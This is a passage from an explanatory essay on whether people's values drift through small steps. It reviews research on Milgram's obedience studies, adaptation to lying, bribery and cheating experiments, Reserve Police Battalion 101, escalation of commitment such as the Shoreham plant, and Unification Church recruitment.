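Even after arguing for the policy, the average student in the replication firmly opposed it, rating it about 2.6 out of 9. If each further essay added another half point, a typical student would need to write about six in all to move from the neutral group's level to the middle of the scale. This assumes that each shift lasts until the next essay and that later essays work as well as the first. The replication tested neither assumption, since each student wrote one essay and gave an opinion immediately afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues note that most dissonance experiments also measure attitudes immediately.

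Longer commitments outside the laboratory offer some indirect evidence. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, draws on studies of military conscription and of hazing, the ordeals that American student fraternities impose on new members. It reports that forced or effortful participation did not make people's attitudes fit what they had done, and that hazing did not predict greater solidarity. Conscription is a poor test of the versions of the theory that require free choice, because conscripts have little choice. Hazing tests those versions better, since students choose to join a fraternity and can leave.

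None of this research tests the step model directly, which would require following the same people through a long series of voluntary acts and measuring their attitudes after each one. A direct test would also have to measure people's values, not just their opinions about tuition fees. A student who comes to see some merit in higher fees may have learned a new argument about how universities pay for teaching, while still caring about the same things as before.

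## Does wrongdoing grow by small steps?

Displaying a lawn sign or writing an essay about tuition fees hurts nobody, but in the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, led people through a long series of small steps towards something that looked seriously harmful. Milgram (1963) told each participant that he would be the "teacher" in a study of punishment and memory. Whenever a "learner" in the next room gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to give him an electric shock one switch higher than the last. The generator's 30 switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and the labels near the top read "Danger: Severe Shock" and "XXX". The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks.

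Of the 40 men in this version, 26 went to 450 volts, and none refused before 300. Psychiatrists, students and other adults had expected most people to refuse by 150 volts, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Other versions produced less obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% reached the maximum.

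### Did the gradation make people obey?

Gilbert (1981), in *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies*, argued that the graded series of shocks helped produce the obedience. A teacher who has given 15 volts has little reason to refuse 30, and then little reason to refuse 45. On this view, the experiment is a foot-in-the-door procedure repeated 29 times. Each 15-volt step is also a smaller increase relative to the shock before it. The second switch doubles the first, the tenth adds 11% to the ninth, and the thirtieth adds about 3% to the twenty-ninth. A teacher who compared each shock only with the previous one would therefore find it increasingly hard to justify stopping.

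Refusals in Milgram's obedience experiments clustered at particular voltages. If small steps alone explained obedience, refusals should follow no particular pattern or become rarer as the voltage rises. In the 1963 version, the learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. Eleven of the 14 men who refused stopped at one of the three switches from 300 to 330 volts. In later versions the learner complained aloud, and at 150 volts he demanded for the first time to be let out. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed eight experiments and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts in every one. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at that switch but not reliably more at any other. Refusals did not increase in step with the learner's expressions of pain.

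The voltage at that switch rose by the usual 15 volts, but the learner no longer agreed to take part, and some teachers apparently took this as a reason to reconsider the whole procedure. Gilbert's account fits the finding if small steps keep people going only until something interrupts them. In that case the small steps explain less, because a person who has already given nine shocks can still stop when given a good reason.

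Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, reports that 79% of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts continued to the end. That is an average refusal rate of about 1.2% per switch over the remaining 20 switches. Growing commitment could explain such a low rate, but so could selection. The people most inclined to refuse had already left, so the rate would have fallen even if nobody who stayed had changed.

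Separating these explanations requires a group that starts with a strong shock. In *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks* (2016), Doliński and Grzyb asked some participants to go straight to 150 volts. The results did not support Gilbert's interpretation. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017), Grzyb and Doliński wrote that it "has not been demonstrated empirically yet".

The comparison is a weak test, though. For ethical reasons, modern versions of the experiment end at the tenth switch, so they can't show what would happen if someone asked for 450 volts at the outset. Nearly everyone obeys as far as the tenth switch, including 35 of 40 people in the 2017 experiment. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports 36 of 40 in the standard condition of a later experiment. When about nine people in ten obey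 anyway, raising the voltage gradually can't add much. The 2025 experiment also left out the learner's demand to be released, which had prompted the most refusals in Packer's analysis.

Other features of the situation mattered a great deal. According to The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, the most powerful was whether the experimenter told the teacher to keep raising the shocks. When teachers could choose the level themselves, very few reached the maximum, even though the generator had the same small steps. So the small steps were not enough on their own. People also needed continued pressure to go higher, which the money provides in the story of Gandhi's pills.

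People also disliked openly defying the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 11% of teachers completed the series when they could stop without confronting him, compared with 55% when they couldn't. Small steps aren't needed to explain that difference. Polite pressure also worked better than orders. The experimenter's milder prompts, such as "Please continue", usually succeeded, but teachers who were told they had no choice refused outright.

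Obedience in these experiments is weak evidence that anyone's values changed. Many participants hesitated, argued and showed severe strain as they went on, which suggests that they still thought it wrong to hurt the learner. Milgram believed that they had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and acted as the experimenter's instruments. But fully obedient participants later assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves, which only partly fits his explanation. Some participants also suspected that the shocks were fake, which makes even their conduct hard to interpret.

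### Does lying get easier with practice?

Emotional adaptation, the fading of a feeling with repetition, would come closer to value drift. If a person avoids lying partly because it feels bad, and that feeling fades each time he lies, he gradually loses one of his reasons to object to lying. Unlike dissonance, this doesn't require him to notice a conflict or invent an argument.

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, looked for such a process using photographs of jars of pennies. The participant, acting as an adviser, saw a large, clear picture of each jar, knew the range of possible amounts, and told a partner how much money he thought it held. The partner, who was working with the researchers, had a poorer picture and made the final estimate. The adviser believed the partner did not know how the adviser's pay worked.

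*The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary on the experiment, describes how the researchers varied who would benefit if the partner guessed too high. The last two arrangements below come from an additional experiment without brain scans.

| Effect of an estimate that was too high | Did the adviser's exaggeration grow with repetition? |
|---|---|
| Adviser gains, partner loses | Yes |
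| Both gain | Yes |
| Adviser loses, partner gains | No |
| Adviser gains, partner unaffected | Yes |
| Partner gains, adviser unaffected | No |

Advisers exaggerated most when both players gained, presumably because they could tell themselves that they were helping. But their exaggeration grew only when they gained from it themselves, whether it helped or hurt the partner. The growth was small and gradual over 60 rounds, and the rules gave no extra reward for waiting to exaggerate more. The advisers increased their lies without being asked, whereas Milgram's experimenter asked for a bigger shock each time.

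The researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants and focused on the amygdala, a region that responds strongly to emotional events. Its response to a lie of a given size weakened as the session went on. For example, overstating a jar's value by £5 late in the session produced less activity than doing so near the start.

They then asked whether the weakening predicted the next lie. For each round, they divided the amygdala's response by the size of the lie. When this ratio fell from one round to the next, the adviser tended to exaggerate more in the round after that. The order matters because a fall that came only after the bigger lie could not have helped cause it.

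The researchers varied the payments at random so that advisers could not predict what a particular lie would earn. This guarded against the possibility that the brain was just getting used to winning money. The signal also stayed steadier when there was no dishonesty to adapt to, so time alone does not explain its decline.

Even so, the scans do not show that people felt less guilty. Engelmann and Fehr point out that a blunted emotional response should also lower bodily arousal, which the experiment did not measure. They also ask whether people notice their standards slipping. Fear of discovery could fade in the same way as guilt, because an adviser who exaggerates round after round without anyone objecting learns that he is unlikely to be caught. He would then tell bigger lies because they seemed less risky, while caring about honesty as much as before.

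The link between the amygdala's response and the next lie is a correlation. Changing the response directly would better test whether it affects lying. Engelmann and Fehr suggest doing this with drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger that affects how strongly the amygdala reacts. They predict that people whose reactions were dampened would get used to lying more easily.

The brain result needs direct replication because it depends on 25 people and on small changes between neighbouring rounds, but none appears to have been published by October 2026. The growth in lying has somewhat better support, because the pattern of selfish gain appeared again in the additional experiment. That growth fits poorly with the meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues, in which one bad act did not reliably lead to another, but experiments that measure only two acts could miss a slight increase over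 60 repetitions. It is unclear whether the adaptation lasts beyond the session, or whether someone who has grown used to overstating the contents of jars would be any more willing to lie to a friend.

### Gradual and abrupt temptation

People caught in large frauds often describe a gradual descent. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. His secretary, quoted by Engelmann and Fehr, recalled him saying that a person takes a little, gets comfortable, and then "it snowballs into something big". Such accounts are poor evidence, because a swindler has an obvious reason to prefer a story in which he never chose the whole crime, and because people who stole a little and then stopped rarely appear in the newspapers.

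In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in four experiments that gave people several chances to cheat for money. Some participants faced a temptation that grew gradually from round to round, while others faced a large one abruptly. People cheated roughly twice as much when the temptation grew gradually. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, reasoning that makes a wrong act seem acceptable, such as telling oneself that everybody does it or that nobody gets hurt. People need only a small excuse for a small offence, and they can then use it again for the next one.

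They also found that people were less likely to escalate if the experimenters had first put them in a cautious frame of mind, concerned with avoiding mistakes and meeting obligations. This suggests that escalation is not automatic. It also suggests a different process from the one in the jar experiment, because a person can produce excuses without any change in how lying feels. The excuses might even allow the feeling to fade.

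Bribery experiments produced the opposite result. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) had participants play the heads of companies competing for a public contract, who could bribe the official awarding it. Inviting the official to a banquet was a minor bribe, and paying for a private holiday was a severe one. Some participants could offer the banquet first and then the holiday. Others could offer the holiday straight away, with no smaller bribe before it.

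Across four experiments, people were more likely to pay the severe bribe when the opportunity came abruptly than when it came gradually, with reported odds 4.82 times higher. If 20% of people paid it after the gradual approach, about 55% would pay it after the abrupt one. The difference is large and in the opposite direction to what the step model predicts. The researchers kept the payoffs the same on both routes, so profit doesn't explain the difference, and neither do participants' judgements of how wrong the acts were.

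Köbis and colleagues suggest that a single severe act may be easier to justify than a series of acts. Someone who offers a banquet and then the holiday has to excuse himself twice instead of once, and the second offer makes it harder to believe that the first was an exception. Welsh and colleagues assume the reverse, that an excuse gets easier to use after the first time. Both could be true of different excuses. "Everybody does it" works just as well when repeated, but "just this once" is harder to believe the second time.

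The experiments also raised the temptation in different ways. Welsh and colleagues controlled how the opportunity for cheating grew, whereas the bribery game let people on the gradual route decide whether to take the smaller step. A person willing to bend the rules a little could pay for a banquet and stop there, but a person offered only the holiday had to choose between severe bribery and none. Some of the people who chose the holiday might have settled for the banquet if it had been available. In that case, the small step replaced the large one instead of leading to it.

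Moral licensing might also have contributed. Participants on the abrupt route had a clean record when they reached the large bribe and may have felt they had earned a lapse, though the evidence for licensing is weak. None of these explanations has been tested well enough to settle the matter. A useful experiment would give everyone the same final temptation and separately vary whether the temptation increased gradually, whether people could choose the intermediate steps, and how many acts they had to justify.

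Both sets of experiments used small sums, and in the bribery game everyone knew there was no real contract or official. Real offenders also risk being caught. Gradual fraud might last longer because colleagues and auditors are slower to notice it, even if people find it no easier to commit. If so, a large theft that followed many small ones would be better evidence of what escapes notice than of how a thief's conscience changes.

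### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Grzyb and Doliński use the crimes of Nazi Germany to illustrate how small steps might lead to murder. In their account, Germans first painted a Star of David on the window of a Jewish shop, then found it easier to throw a stone through the window, and eventually killed people. This plausibly describes how persecution developed across the country, but it does not show that the individuals who killed had taken the earlier steps, or that those who painted the windows became killers.

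*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, examines how one group of men began to kill. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg who were too old for the army. On the morning of 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, ordered them to round up the village's Jews, send the men of working age to a labour camp and shoot the rest. Trapp was visibly upset and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day.

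Most of the men had done nothing like pressing Milgram's first switch before this. They learned what they had to do only a few hours before doing it. They were somewhat prepared, since they had lived for nine years under a government that persecuted Jews, and some had guarded trains that deported Jews from Hamburg. But shooting a woman or a child at close range is far more extreme than guarding a train, and no series of slightly worse acts came in between.

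The men's reactions also suggest that their feelings had not adapted beforehand. Some who started shooting asked to stop, and others slipped away or missed on purpose. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it. Afterwards many were shaken and angry, ate little and drank heavily.

The killing became routine in later massacres. The battalion often left most of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, or rounded up victims for the trains to the Treblinka extermination camp. Both spared the men some of the horror of killing face to face. When they had to shoot again themselves, they found it easier. Some became eager, and officers could usually find enough volunteers for small patrols that hunted Jews hiding in the forests. By the end, the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 people and deporting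 45,000 more.

This looks like emotional adaptation, but the evidence comes mainly from interrogations by West German prosecutors in the 1960s. The men were recalling events from twenty years before and had strong reasons to appear reluctant. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same material in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and argued that the men killed because they already believed that Jews deserved to die. If he was right, the first massacre required little change in their values. Browning puts more weight on conformity, deference to authority and unwillingness to leave the killing to comrades, pressures that could make a man shoot even if he thought it wrong. Growing used to killing may help explain how the battalion carried on for more than a year, but it cannot explain why so few men stepped forward on the first morning.

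## Why do people put more into a course that is failing?

In the experiments on lying and bribery, people could profit from each further step, but people also persist with things that are losing them money. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after it has begun to fail, as when a company keeps funding a product that nobody buys. Each new sum may look modest beside what has already been spent, even if nobody would have agreed to the total at the start. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. In standard economic theory, it should not affect the next decision, because it is lost whatever the person chooses.

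### Staw's investment decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a finance executive at an invented company. Profits at its consumer and industrial divisions had fallen for ten years. The company had $10 million for research and development, all of which went to one division. Each student then saw accounts from five years later in the scenario and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

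Some students made the first decision themselves and briefly wrote down their reasons, while others read that another executive had made it. Staw also varied the outcome, so that either the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Students gave the chosen division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had failed.

Nobody can say what the right sum to invest in a struggling division would have been. It may need investment more than a healthy one does, and five bad years don't prove that it can't recover. Researchers therefore compare people who made the first decision with people who inherited it. Both groups see the same accounts, so if those who made the decision invest more, researchers count the difference as escalation.

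In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) used a German version of Staw's case with students in Göttingen. In three of their experiments, everyone learned that the chosen division had failed, read expert reports about its prospects, and could then invest up to €20 million in it.

| How participants got the reports | Participants | Invested by those who made the first choice | Invested by those who inherited it | Difference in standard deviations |
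|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose up to six of twelve | 204 | €10.00 million | €8.56 million | about 0.3 |
| Chose four of eight | 164 | €11.48 million | €8.66 million | about 0.6 |
| Received four | 204 | €10.05 million | €7.74 million | about 0.6 |

People responsible for the first decision gave the failing division an extra 7% to 14% of the budget, compared with people who had inherited the project. Even those who escalated gave it only about half of the money. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only people who were responsible for a failure, and reported no escalation because these participants either split the money evenly or cut the failing division's share. In Göttingen, an even split counted as escalation because people who had inherited the project gave it less.

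The comparison is also flawed because someone who picks the consumer division probably thinks it the better prospect, while someone who inherits that choice may have preferred the other. Five years later, the person who chose it might invest more simply because he still holds his original opinion. Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues showed in 2009 that such preferences can contribute to the responsibility effect, and to that extent people escalate without having changed.

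### Four reasons to continue

Staw attributed escalation to self-justification, an idea from dissonance theory. People whose choice has gone badly want to show that it was sound, and they still can if the project eventually succeeds. If so, escalation should depend on whether they made the choice themselves and whether it went badly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a test with 257 undergraduates, found that both factors contribute to escalation but that it can occur without them, so self-justification can't be the whole explanation.

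People may also continue because stopping feels like wasting what they have already spent. In 1981 Senator Jim Sasser defended further spending on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal in the American South, by arguing that ending it so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". This sunk-cost effect should grow with the amount spent, whoever spent it. In Staw's experiment the company had spent the same $10 million whether or not the student had made the decision, so sunk cost alone cannot explain why responsibility mattered.

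Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested the effect with something people had worked for. Participants earned a lottery by completing a task and could then exchange it for one that was at least as good in every respect and better in some. Even so, 23% kept the lottery they had earned. People tend to value things more once they own them, but that tendency accounted for only about a third of the effect.

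People may also put more into a failing course because losses make them more willing to take risks. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose a firm has lost $10 million and can spend another $5 million on a rescue with a 30% chance of recovering the full $15 million. If it stops, it loses $10 million. If it tries the rescue, it loses an average of 0.7 × $15 million, or $10.5 million, so a manager who cares only about the average should stop. But if the pain of a loss grows with its square root, stopping hurts by √10, or 3.16, while the rescue hurts by an average of 0.7 × √15, or 2.71, so the rescue seems better. The square root is only an illustration, but other curves that flatten enough give the same result.

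On this account, people who inherit a project are less likely to escalate because they don't feel the earlier loss as their own. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined the problem using the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it came with a financial loss and whether they had made the first investment themselves. These results are consistent with both risk-seeking and self-justification.

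Finally, people may misread the evidence. A 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks, with 12 people in each group, is the main reason many researchers believed that people responsible for a failure look for information that supports their decision. Those responsible for a failing project preferred information about its past, which Conlon and Parks interpreted as a search for justification. But the report they chose most often gave reasons for earlier successes and failures. When Schultze and colleagues had other people rate the available items, that report stood out as useful for making a good decision.

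The Göttingen students did not avoid unwelcome evidence. They could read up to six of twelve reports, half of them in favour of further funding and half against. On average they read 5.8, chosen almost equally from the two sides, whether or not they had made the first decision. In the next experiment, students also rated the reports' credibility, relevance and expertise from 0 to 10. Compared with people who had no investment to decide on, students responsible for the failure shifted their ratings by an average of 0.40 points in favour of continuing. The other students showed no shift. Statistically, the biased ratings accounted for about a third of the effect of responsibility on investment.

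The students may have decided to reinvest before they read anything, and then rated the reports to match. Schultze and colleagues tested this by making the arguments in some reports deliberately weak. One report, for example, blamed a crisis in European exports on the dollar's ties to the Argentine peso. Stronger arguments for continuing raised the average investment from €7.50 million to €9.76 million, and stronger arguments against it lowered the average from €9.65 million to €7.73 million, so the students were evidently still open to persuasion. But in this experiment, those responsible for the failure rated the reports almost neutrally, while the others leaned towards stopping, so it is less clear which group was biased. The researchers suspect that the comparison ratings were slightly inaccurate.

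### How well has the finding held up?

A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes from research between 1976 and 2013 found clear evidence for the sunk-cost effect. It separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about funding the next stage of a project, which are closer to Staw's case. People's tendency to use something because they paid for it fades with time. Older adults were less prone to the sunk-cost effect than younger ones, but familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably reduce it.

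*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated experiments from 2001 in which people had cared less about wasted time than about wasted money. It found a sunk cost effect for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.32 for time and 0.23 for money, with overlapping margins of error.

In many of these studies, participants only imagine a situation, and people may act differently in a real one. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), cite an experiment in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a behavioural task.

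Their own experiment failed to replicate Staw's result. The 365 participants read his case in Polish and invested more in the division that was doing better, regardless of who had made the first decision. Scores on tests of numerical skill and reflective thinking did not predict escalation either. If the four conditions were equal in size, the study had about a 96% chance of detecting a responsibility effect as large as the one in the last Göttingen experiment (0.56 standard deviations), but only about a 57% chance of detecting one as small as that in the top row of the table (0.32).

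Białek and colleagues also left out the written reasons that Staw had asked for, because writing them might affect what people remember. But people who have written down their reasons have more to defend, so leaving out this step could have removed part of what caused the original effect. Instead of using attention checks, the researchers excluded 60 people who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Earlier attempts had mixed results. One found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none in a marketing task, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

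FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists the results of a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. The first of that paper's two experiments found no evidence of stability over time. The preregistered work in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's findings.

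The responsibility effect is probably real in some settings, but it is less reliable than its reputation. Better tests have not supported the claim that people avoid evidence against their project. The claim that they judge such evidence unfairly is more promising, though its most direct support comes from two experiments in one laboratory. A 2012 meta-analysis of escalation research treated sunk cost as one cause among several, which seems right because no single explanation fits all the results well.

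### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Staw's students made only one further investment. Ross and Staw (1993) published a case study of a project whose builders kept investing for more than two decades, the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company planned to build the plant for about $75 million, and construction began in 1973. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, federal regulators demanded better emergency plans. In 1983 the surrounding county concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning, but the company finished the plant anyway. In 1989 the company agreed with New York State to close Shoreham, which had by then cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial operation.

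The final cost was nearly 70 times the early estimate, a rise of about 20% a year. General inflation accounts for less than a fourfold increase over the period. If the managers had compared the cost with the original budget, they would have seen that the project had gone badly wrong, but not whether they should stop. Suppose a plant has already cost $4 billion and needs another $500 million. If the finished plant would be worth $1 billion, completing it is sensible, even though starting it was a mistake. A long series of such decisions can lead to a disastrous total cost even if no one commits the sunk cost fallacy.

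The company also had a financial reason to keep going. A regulated utility can usually charge its customers for a working plant more easily than for an abandoned one, so some of the money already spent was not a sunk cost. The agreement to close Shoreham let the company raise its electricity prices, which made the plant easier to give up.

People remember Shoreham because it ended badly, but some cases that looked much the same while under way ended well. In 2008 the US government committed $85 billion to rescuing the insurer AIG. The commitment soon grew to $172 billion, and in 2009 government auditors were very unsure whether AIG could repay it. Researchers cited the rescue as a likely example of escalation, but the government eventually recovered its money and made a profit.

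### Does the spending change the goal?

When people escalate their commitment to a failing course, they usually keep the same goal but become willing to spend more on it. Shoreham's managers could have spent billions more than planned and still wanted what the company had wanted in the 1960s, a plant that sold electricity at a profit. Escalation becomes value drift only if people change the goal to justify the spending. The managers' values would have drifted if they had come to care about finishing the plant for its own sake, even if it was sure to lose money.

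Some theorists expect commitment to have this effect. Gerald Salancik wrote in 1977 that commitment "is what makes us like what we do". The experiments with Staw's case don't show it, however, because they measure only how much people invest and sometimes how they judge the evidence. A student who overrates a hopeful report is mistaken about the division's prospects but may want profit as much as ever.

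The nearest evidence concerns moral judgement. In the preregistered experiments behind *Wronging past rights*, researchers tested whether sunk costs also distort how people judge immoral acts, and concluded that they do. They had considered that immorality might cancel the effect, since people who learn that harsh interrogation does not prevent terrorist attacks might find it too repugnant to continue, whatever it had already cost. A distorted moral judgement is closer to a change in values than a funding decision is, but someone can excuse one harmful project because of what it has cost without caring less about harm in general. To show value drift, researchers would have to measure what people want from a project before they invest and again after repeated failures, then check whether their priorities had moved towards whatever the project could still achieve.

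### What helps people stop?

People are less likely to put more into a failing course when they have a clear standard for judging its results. In a laboratory study published in 1999, people repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product, which eventually did badly for everyone. Those who had received ambiguous results early on increased their spending, while those who had received clear results did not. Giving people a standard for judging the results reduced the escalation. A stopping rule goes further by fixing in advance the total cost or the result at which a project must end, though someone still has to enforce it. Gandhi's fence at 95 similarly limits the number of pills he takes.

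If people escalate to justify themselves, replacing the decision-maker should help. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation, but it argues that successors can inherit the commitment if they feel connected to the person who made the first decision. So a successor from the same team might help less than an outsider.

People are also more willing to end a failing project when stopping is described as taking action, perhaps because bad news makes them want to do something. Good evidence against continuing also makes them more willing to stop, as it did with the Göttingen students.

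Any method that makes people quit sooner will also make them abandon some projects that would have recovered. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) studied the effects of having persisted too long with a failing project and of having dropped a promising one too early. How far managers escalated their commitment next time depended partly on which mistake they had last made, and partly on the regret they expected to feel.

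## Do cults recruit by small steps?

A recruit who has spent two weeks at a religious retreat has a sunk cost too, and leaving would mean admitting they were a mistake. Popular accounts of cults describe recruitment as a series of invitations, each slightly more demanding than the last, that ends with a convert giving up a career and a family. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the Unification Church of the late 1970s. Its members, whom outsiders called Moonies, believed that its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah.

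### From a bus stop to membership

The church typically invited a stranger to a meal, then to a two-day workshop, then to several weeks of further workshops, and only then to membership. The Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) contains detailed accounts of this route from two former members who sued the church. One of them, David Molko, was 27 and had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar examination when two members spoke to him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979.

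| When | What members asked of him | What they told him |
|---|---|---|
| First evening | Come to dinner, then leave at once for a farm a few hours away | They did social and environmental work and had no religious connection |
| Second full day | Stay a little longer, when he wanted to go home | The group was the "Creative Community Project" and had no link to a religious organisation |
| Third full day | Keep attending lectures | Its ideas came from many thinkers, including Aristotle, Jefferson and Moon |
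| First Friday | Stay a few more days, starting with a weekend at another camp | Nothing new about who they were |
| Day 12 | Stay and work through his confusion | The group was part of the Unification Church |
| Next five to seven weeks | Complete "advanced training" | His parents were agents of Satan |
| April | Give $6,000 and, at around that time, become a formal member | The church desperately needed money for taxes |

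At the farm, called Boonville, exercise, lectures and discussions filled the day, and a member went with Molko wherever he walked. Nobody locked him in. When he asked to leave, members told him that a bus left at 3 a.m., then urged him to stay because they said important talks were coming.

The other plaintiff, Tracy Leal, was 19 and changing buses in San Francisco when members invited her to dinner. She told them that she didn't want to get involved with a religious group, and they replied that the group's members came from different religious backgrounds. On her second day at Boonville she asked whether they were Moonies, and a director of the camp said no. Members told her the truth 22 days after meeting her. She stayed, and became a formal member after another month of lectures in Colorado.

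Apart from the sudden trip to the farm, most of these requests were small. The recruit only had to stay a few more days where he already was. The recruiters also made each step look smaller by hiding where it led. Gandhi knows what his pills do, but Molko could not weigh up joining the Unification Church while nobody had mentioned it. By the time he found out, on day 12, saying no meant walking out on people he had lived with for nearly two weeks, which was harder than turning down an invitation from strangers at a bus stop.

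Both accounts come from people with a reason to stress the deception. They were suing for damages, and they had left only after deprogrammers hired by their parents abducted them from the street to talk them out of their beliefs. But the church conceded, for the purposes of that stage of the case, that its members had knowingly lied about who they were. A dissenting opinion in the same case, published as *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, emphasised Molko's testimony that he went because he wanted to become a better person and already felt drawn to the group by his second day at Boonville.

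Other recruits told similar stories. The New York Review of Books retold how a young man called Chris signed up for another week at Boonville and then pledged three more, without learning whose farm it was. In England, a reporter for The Spectator (1981) spent a weekend with the church in a house that had pictures of Moon around it, but nobody said who he was. But one member she met, a Finn, had joined "almost at once" after getting a leaflet from another Finn in the street.

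Concealment was far from universal. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of the main British study, reports that 18% of American members said they had not realised until after joining that it was Moon's church. That figure covers only people who were still members, so it misses anyone who found out and left.

### How many people stayed?

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter gave psychological tests to 104 potential recruits during a 21-day sequence of workshops in the United States. He reported in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% left after the first two days and 9% (nine people) eventually joined. Fewer than 6% (about six people) were still members after a year, according to a summary by the American Psychological Association (1987).

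The British figures come from *The making of a moonie* (Barker, 1984). Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Fewer than 10% joined for more than a week (the figure usually quoted is 8%), and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years.

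Some later writers say that 90% of Barker's group had no further involvement with the church, which is a stronger claim than saying that 90% did not join. In Galanter's study, about 21 of the 95 people who never joined still went on to further workshops. Both studies begin with people who had already agreed to attend and leave out everyone who ignored the recruiter in the street, so the church's success rate with the general public must have been far lower.

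The church's recruitment may also have been gentler in London than in California. Langone (2005), a psychologist and critic of cults, describes the Boonville programme there as systematic, relatively effective and perhaps extreme even within the Unification Church. We therefore can't infer from a rate measured in London what share of Boonville's visitors joined.

### Choice or brainwashing?

In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents and some psychologists believed that the church brainwashed its recruits. The idea came from studies of prisoners in Korea and China, some of whom adopted their captors' beliefs under torture, isolation and threats of death. The psychologist Margaret Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson, who examined Molko and Leal for their lawsuit, argued that social pressure alone had left the two unable to judge for themselves.

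Barker disagreed. She thought neither total control nor entirely free choice was likely to explain membership alone, but Sexton quotes her as saying that the answer lies "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole". Techniques that fail with nine people in ten are not irresistible, and their effects are not irreversible if most converts later leave.

The American Psychological Association made a similar case in a brief to the California court, and Barker and other scholars of religion also signed it. They proposed measuring coercion by how far a situation narrows what people do. By that measure, mugging is coercive because nearly everyone hands money to a mugger with a knife, but begging isn't, since most people walk past a healthy beggar. Most people at the workshops declined to join, so they concluded that the workshops were not coercive. The association later withdrew from the brief,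 and the court allowed the fraud claims to go ahead without deciding whether brainwashing exists.

Critics in cult studies answer that a low success rate does not show that the influence was weak on those who stayed. Their logic is right, since peanuts can harm someone with an allergy even though most people eat them safely. The brief had already addressed this objection, saying that experts would first have to identify a group with shared traits and show that its members typically join, much as a skin test can identify people with an allergy before they eat anything. Singer and Benson had not attempted this. Even if they had succeeded, the shared trait might have been a wish for religious community, and joining could then be a sensible choice.

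Part of the disagreement came from whom each side had talked to. In *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, Barker (1986) noted that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members who had been through deprogramming, and that people who left unaided were considerably less hostile to their old movements. Langone compares two surveys of former cult members. In the earlier one, about 70% had been through deprogramming and 44% came from the Unification Church. In his own, 60% had left without any intervention and only 5% came from the Unification Church. He thinks samples like the earlier one led many critics to treat Boonville as typical of all cults.

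Leaving also changes how people describe their time in a group. Van Eck Duymaer van Twist (2017), who works for Inform, a research charity that Barker founded, points out that people who leave on bad terms, or whose new friends disapprove of the group, tend to stress the worst of it. In her experience, coercive control is rarer than stories of mind control. Current members are biased too, so neither their recollections nor those of former members can settle what happened in the workshops.

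The legal dispute was about whether recruits chose freely, not whether their values changed. Someone's values can change profoundly through a series of free choices, as Gandhi's do, while someone deceived into joining can keep the same values. Barker's figures are strong evidence that the techniques were not irresistible, but they don't show whether the workshops changed the people who joined.

### Sorting or changing?

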